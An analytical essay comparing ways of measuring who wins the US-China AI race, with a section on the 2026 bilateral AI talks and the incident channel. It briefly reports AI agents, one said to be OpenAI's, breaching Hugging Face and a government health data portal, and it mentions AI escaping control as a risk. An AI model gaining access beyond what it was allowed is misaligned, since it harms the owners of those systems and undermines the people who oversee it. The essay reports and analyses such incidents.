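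Customers are harder to count than chips. Kahl and Mitre worry that American investment goes mostly to rich partner countries, while China offers much of Africa, Asia and Latin America subsidised infrastructure and AI that is "good enough". A country can raise its share of users this way without earning much from them, though it may still gain influence over technical standards. Kahl and Mitre also fear that China will export surveillance and censorship along with the equipment.

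These measures lead to opposite policies on chip exports. Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Axios reports that Amodei cited competition with China as a reason to control chip exports. Selling chips to China raises the American share of the world's hardware but also helps Chinese companies train better models. A government that wants both the largest ecosystem and the widest lead in models has to give up some of one for the other.

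By late 2026 the United States was allowing China to buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, but there were few orders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was trying to build its own chips and was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the United States is winning if the measure is keeping its lead in computing power, but losing if the measure is keeping customers in China.

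### Use in factories and offices

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through many industries, even if another country invented it or leads in the most advanced sector. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but Ding attributes America's economic rise largely to machine tools, which American firms adopted across many kinds of manufacturing. He explains the difference partly by the number of ordinary engineers a country trains, since most firms need people who can apply a new method rather than discover one.

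Ding's argument shows most clearly how a country would benefit from winning, because wider productive use of a technology directly makes the country richer. The argument depends on the slow adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If AI research began to accelerate itself, the leading developer might change the technology faster than other countries could spread the old version, and the historical cases would be a poor guide.

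It is hard to say who is ahead. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead at putting AI into manufacturing, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding's earlier work found that China was better at producing new technology than at spreading it, but the two judgments may concern different industries and years. Kahl and Mitre agree with Stimson at least about factories, since China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has some plants that run around the clock without workers.

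The available American and Chinese figures for general AI adoption aren't comparable. About 22 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau in 2026 that they used AI. China's State Council has set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. That target has a quantity and a date, which most American statements about winning lack, but officials could meet it by counting phones whose AI assistants go unused. A fair comparison would need to measure how much output AI has added in each country, as the studies of software companies tried to do.

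Even if China and the United States adopted AI equally, the effects could differ. According to Kahl and Mitre, the Chinese government sees automation as a way to cope with an ageing workforce, while sudden unemployment could destabilise the United States. They recommend tax credits to bring AI into American industry, along with retraining and better unemployment benefits, and they count managing the disruption as part of the race.

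### Use in the armed forces

Kahl and Mitre think China has a structural advantage in military use, because the state can require companies to share technology with the armed forces. They wrote that American agencies lacked early access to the newest models and bought technology slowly. The American government has since tried to move faster. Pete Hegseth, who runs the US military, ordered that AI be added to a range of systems on the principle that "speed wins", and announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026.

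Outsiders can't tell which country leads in military use of AI. Counts of drones or contracts are poor measures because a military can raise them by buying equipment that doesn't work well. A better measure would be the time between a model's public release and its use by troops who have tested it, but armies keep most of that information secret. The military benefit is also difficult to observe without a war.

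A measure based on speed could make things worse, because a military could score well by removing the human judgment that prevents accidents. Arbel and Tokson warn that commanders in a race will hand too many decisions to machines, because machines act faster than people can check them. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council similarly says that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear rules reserve particular decisions for people.

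### Advanced AI without a catastrophe

Kahl and Mitre's race to the bottom suggests another definition, under which a country wins if it gets the benefits of advanced AI and avoids a disaster. Both countries can win by this standard. They can also both lose, because an AI that escapes control, or a pathogen that someone designs with AI's help, would spread across borders.

Few people would object to the goal, but it is the hardest to turn into a number, because a catastrophe can't be counted until it happens. Smaller incidents can be counted, but the count depends on honest disclosure. The Hugging Face intrusion is public because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A count of known incidents would make the United States look far more dangerous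 than China, partly because of what Chinese companies haven't disclosed.

Measuring precautions would be less misleading. China and the United States could report the share of powerful models that independent experts tested before release, or how soon each country warned the other about a serious incident. These measures use dates and quantities, and a country couldn't improve its figures by staying silent. Superficial tests could still improve them, so the two governments would have to agree on what a test must cover. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

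### How the winner changes

| Definition of winning | Who leads now | What the definition still needs | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | United States, by months | A date and a stated benefit | Train for the benchmark, or time a release |
| AI computing power | United States, about 7 to 1 | A rule for rented chips | Rent chips abroad |
| Electricity generation | China, more than 2 to 1 | A link to data centres | Count power that no data centre can use |
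| Share of the world's users | Unclear | A definition of a user | Give the product away |
| Productive use | Unclear overall, China in factories | A comparable measure of added output | Count any use as adoption |
| Military use | Not known publicly | A quantity outsiders can check | Count purchases, not performance |
| Advanced AI without catastrophe | Neither or both | Agreed tests and reporting rules | Hide incidents |

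The United States leads most clearly in the categories that concern making AI. China leads in electricity and robots, which matter more as AI moves into physical work. Adding up the rows wouldn't produce an overall winner, because the total would depend on how much each row counted. CFR notes that the United States tends to define the competition as a race to AGI, the definition that suits it best.

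Companies have similar preferences. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said that "China is going to win the AI race". The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* notes that this came a week after Trump decided to keep Nvidia's best chips from China. Huang cited China's energy subsidies and looser rules, which are real advantages, but his company also wanted permission to sell there.

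Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration. It read "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI. He may have changed his mind, or he may see no conflict between the advertisement and the essay. But it would be strange to call an outcome a win if it ended in the handover he fears, and the advertisement's slogan did not exclude that outcome.

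### Whether a lead now predicts who gets there first

A lead in 2026 matters most to people who expect transformative AI soon, because they usually assume that whoever is ahead today will probably build it. The history of the transformer gives good reason to doubt that assumption. Google invented the design and had far more computing power, users and money than OpenAI, but OpenAI used the design to overtake Google in language models. None of those three measures would have predicted the eventual leader.

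The case is weaker evidence about countries, because both companies are American. A table comparing the United States with China would have shown no change. It's also a single case from a period when companies published their best ideas and the most advanced models cost much less to train. Secrecy didn't stop DeepSeek from quickly following OpenAI's reasoning model o1, though. Arbel and Tokson think o1 moved the competition from computing power towards algorithms, which gave Chinese laboratories more room to innovate. But DeepSeek didn't take the lead from OpenAI.

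How well computing power predicts the winner depends on how much it helps with discovery. Suppose one of the two countries will find a decisive new method, and the United States keeps its sevenfold advantage in computing power. If each country's chance is proportional to its computing power, the United States has about an 88 per cent chance of finding the method first. If the chance rises only with the square root of computing power, because each extra experiment adds less, its chance is about 73 per cent. If discovery depends on ideas rather than chips, the chances could be close to even. The American lead therefore helps under most assumptions without guaranteeing a win.

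The answer also depends on the definition of transformative AI. If the term means AI that can do most work at a screen, a lead in models and chips is the best predictor of which country gets there first. If it means AI that can do every valuable task, someone also has to build cheap and capable robots, and China may be better placed to do that. China seems to regard robots as a strategic asset, since it put export controls on certain advanced robots and their components around 1 December (The Business Times, *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*). If transformative AI means a measured jump in economic growth, the first country to reach it could be one that adopts another country's models faster than that country does.

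### What the US–China talks have tested

The US and Chinese governments have begun to test whether both can gain at once. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to Chinese officials, the first talks on AI took place during trade negotiations in September 2026. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council to "AI".

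A warning channel can help both countries even while they compete. Suppose each country has one AI accident a year that spreads to the other, where it does 10 units of damage without a warning and 4 with one. The sender loses 1 unit by giving a warning, because it reveals something about its systems. If both countries send warnings, each avoids 6 units of damage and loses 1, for a net gain of 5. But a government that cares only about its lead subtracts its rival's gain from its own and gets zero. If it sends warnings and its rival doesn't, it loses 1 unit while the rival gains 6. A government that defines winning as staying ahead could therefore see the agreement as pointless or dangerous, even though it would leave both countries better off.

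The channel needs detailed rules to work. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a threshold for telling each other about them, and he suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country might qualify. Chinese participants seem to have similar priorities. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed a shared scale of risks and rules for reporting incidents among the topics for November. The account called for deadlines and consequences for failing to report, and warned against leaving the channel as an oral promise.

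The next agreement was also oral. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it. The two governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do. Xi said publicly that AI should always remain under human control, so the two leaders at least agree on the principle.

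Bessent argued that competition wouldn't affect the military agreement, since a rule against machines starting major operations doesn't depend on who has the better models. That argument is reasonable for a rule that binds both sides equally, but it applies less well to sharing methods for testing advanced models, which Bessent had also named as an aim before the trip. A good test can reveal what a model can do and how its developer trained it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

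The second session of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Early December news reports on relations between the two countries don't mention it and mainly describe new disputes. Washington had warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China, and Beijing had accused Washington of restricting chips to suppress Chinese AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December. The incident channel will have benefited both countries when one uses it to report an accident it could have kept secret and the other limits the damage.
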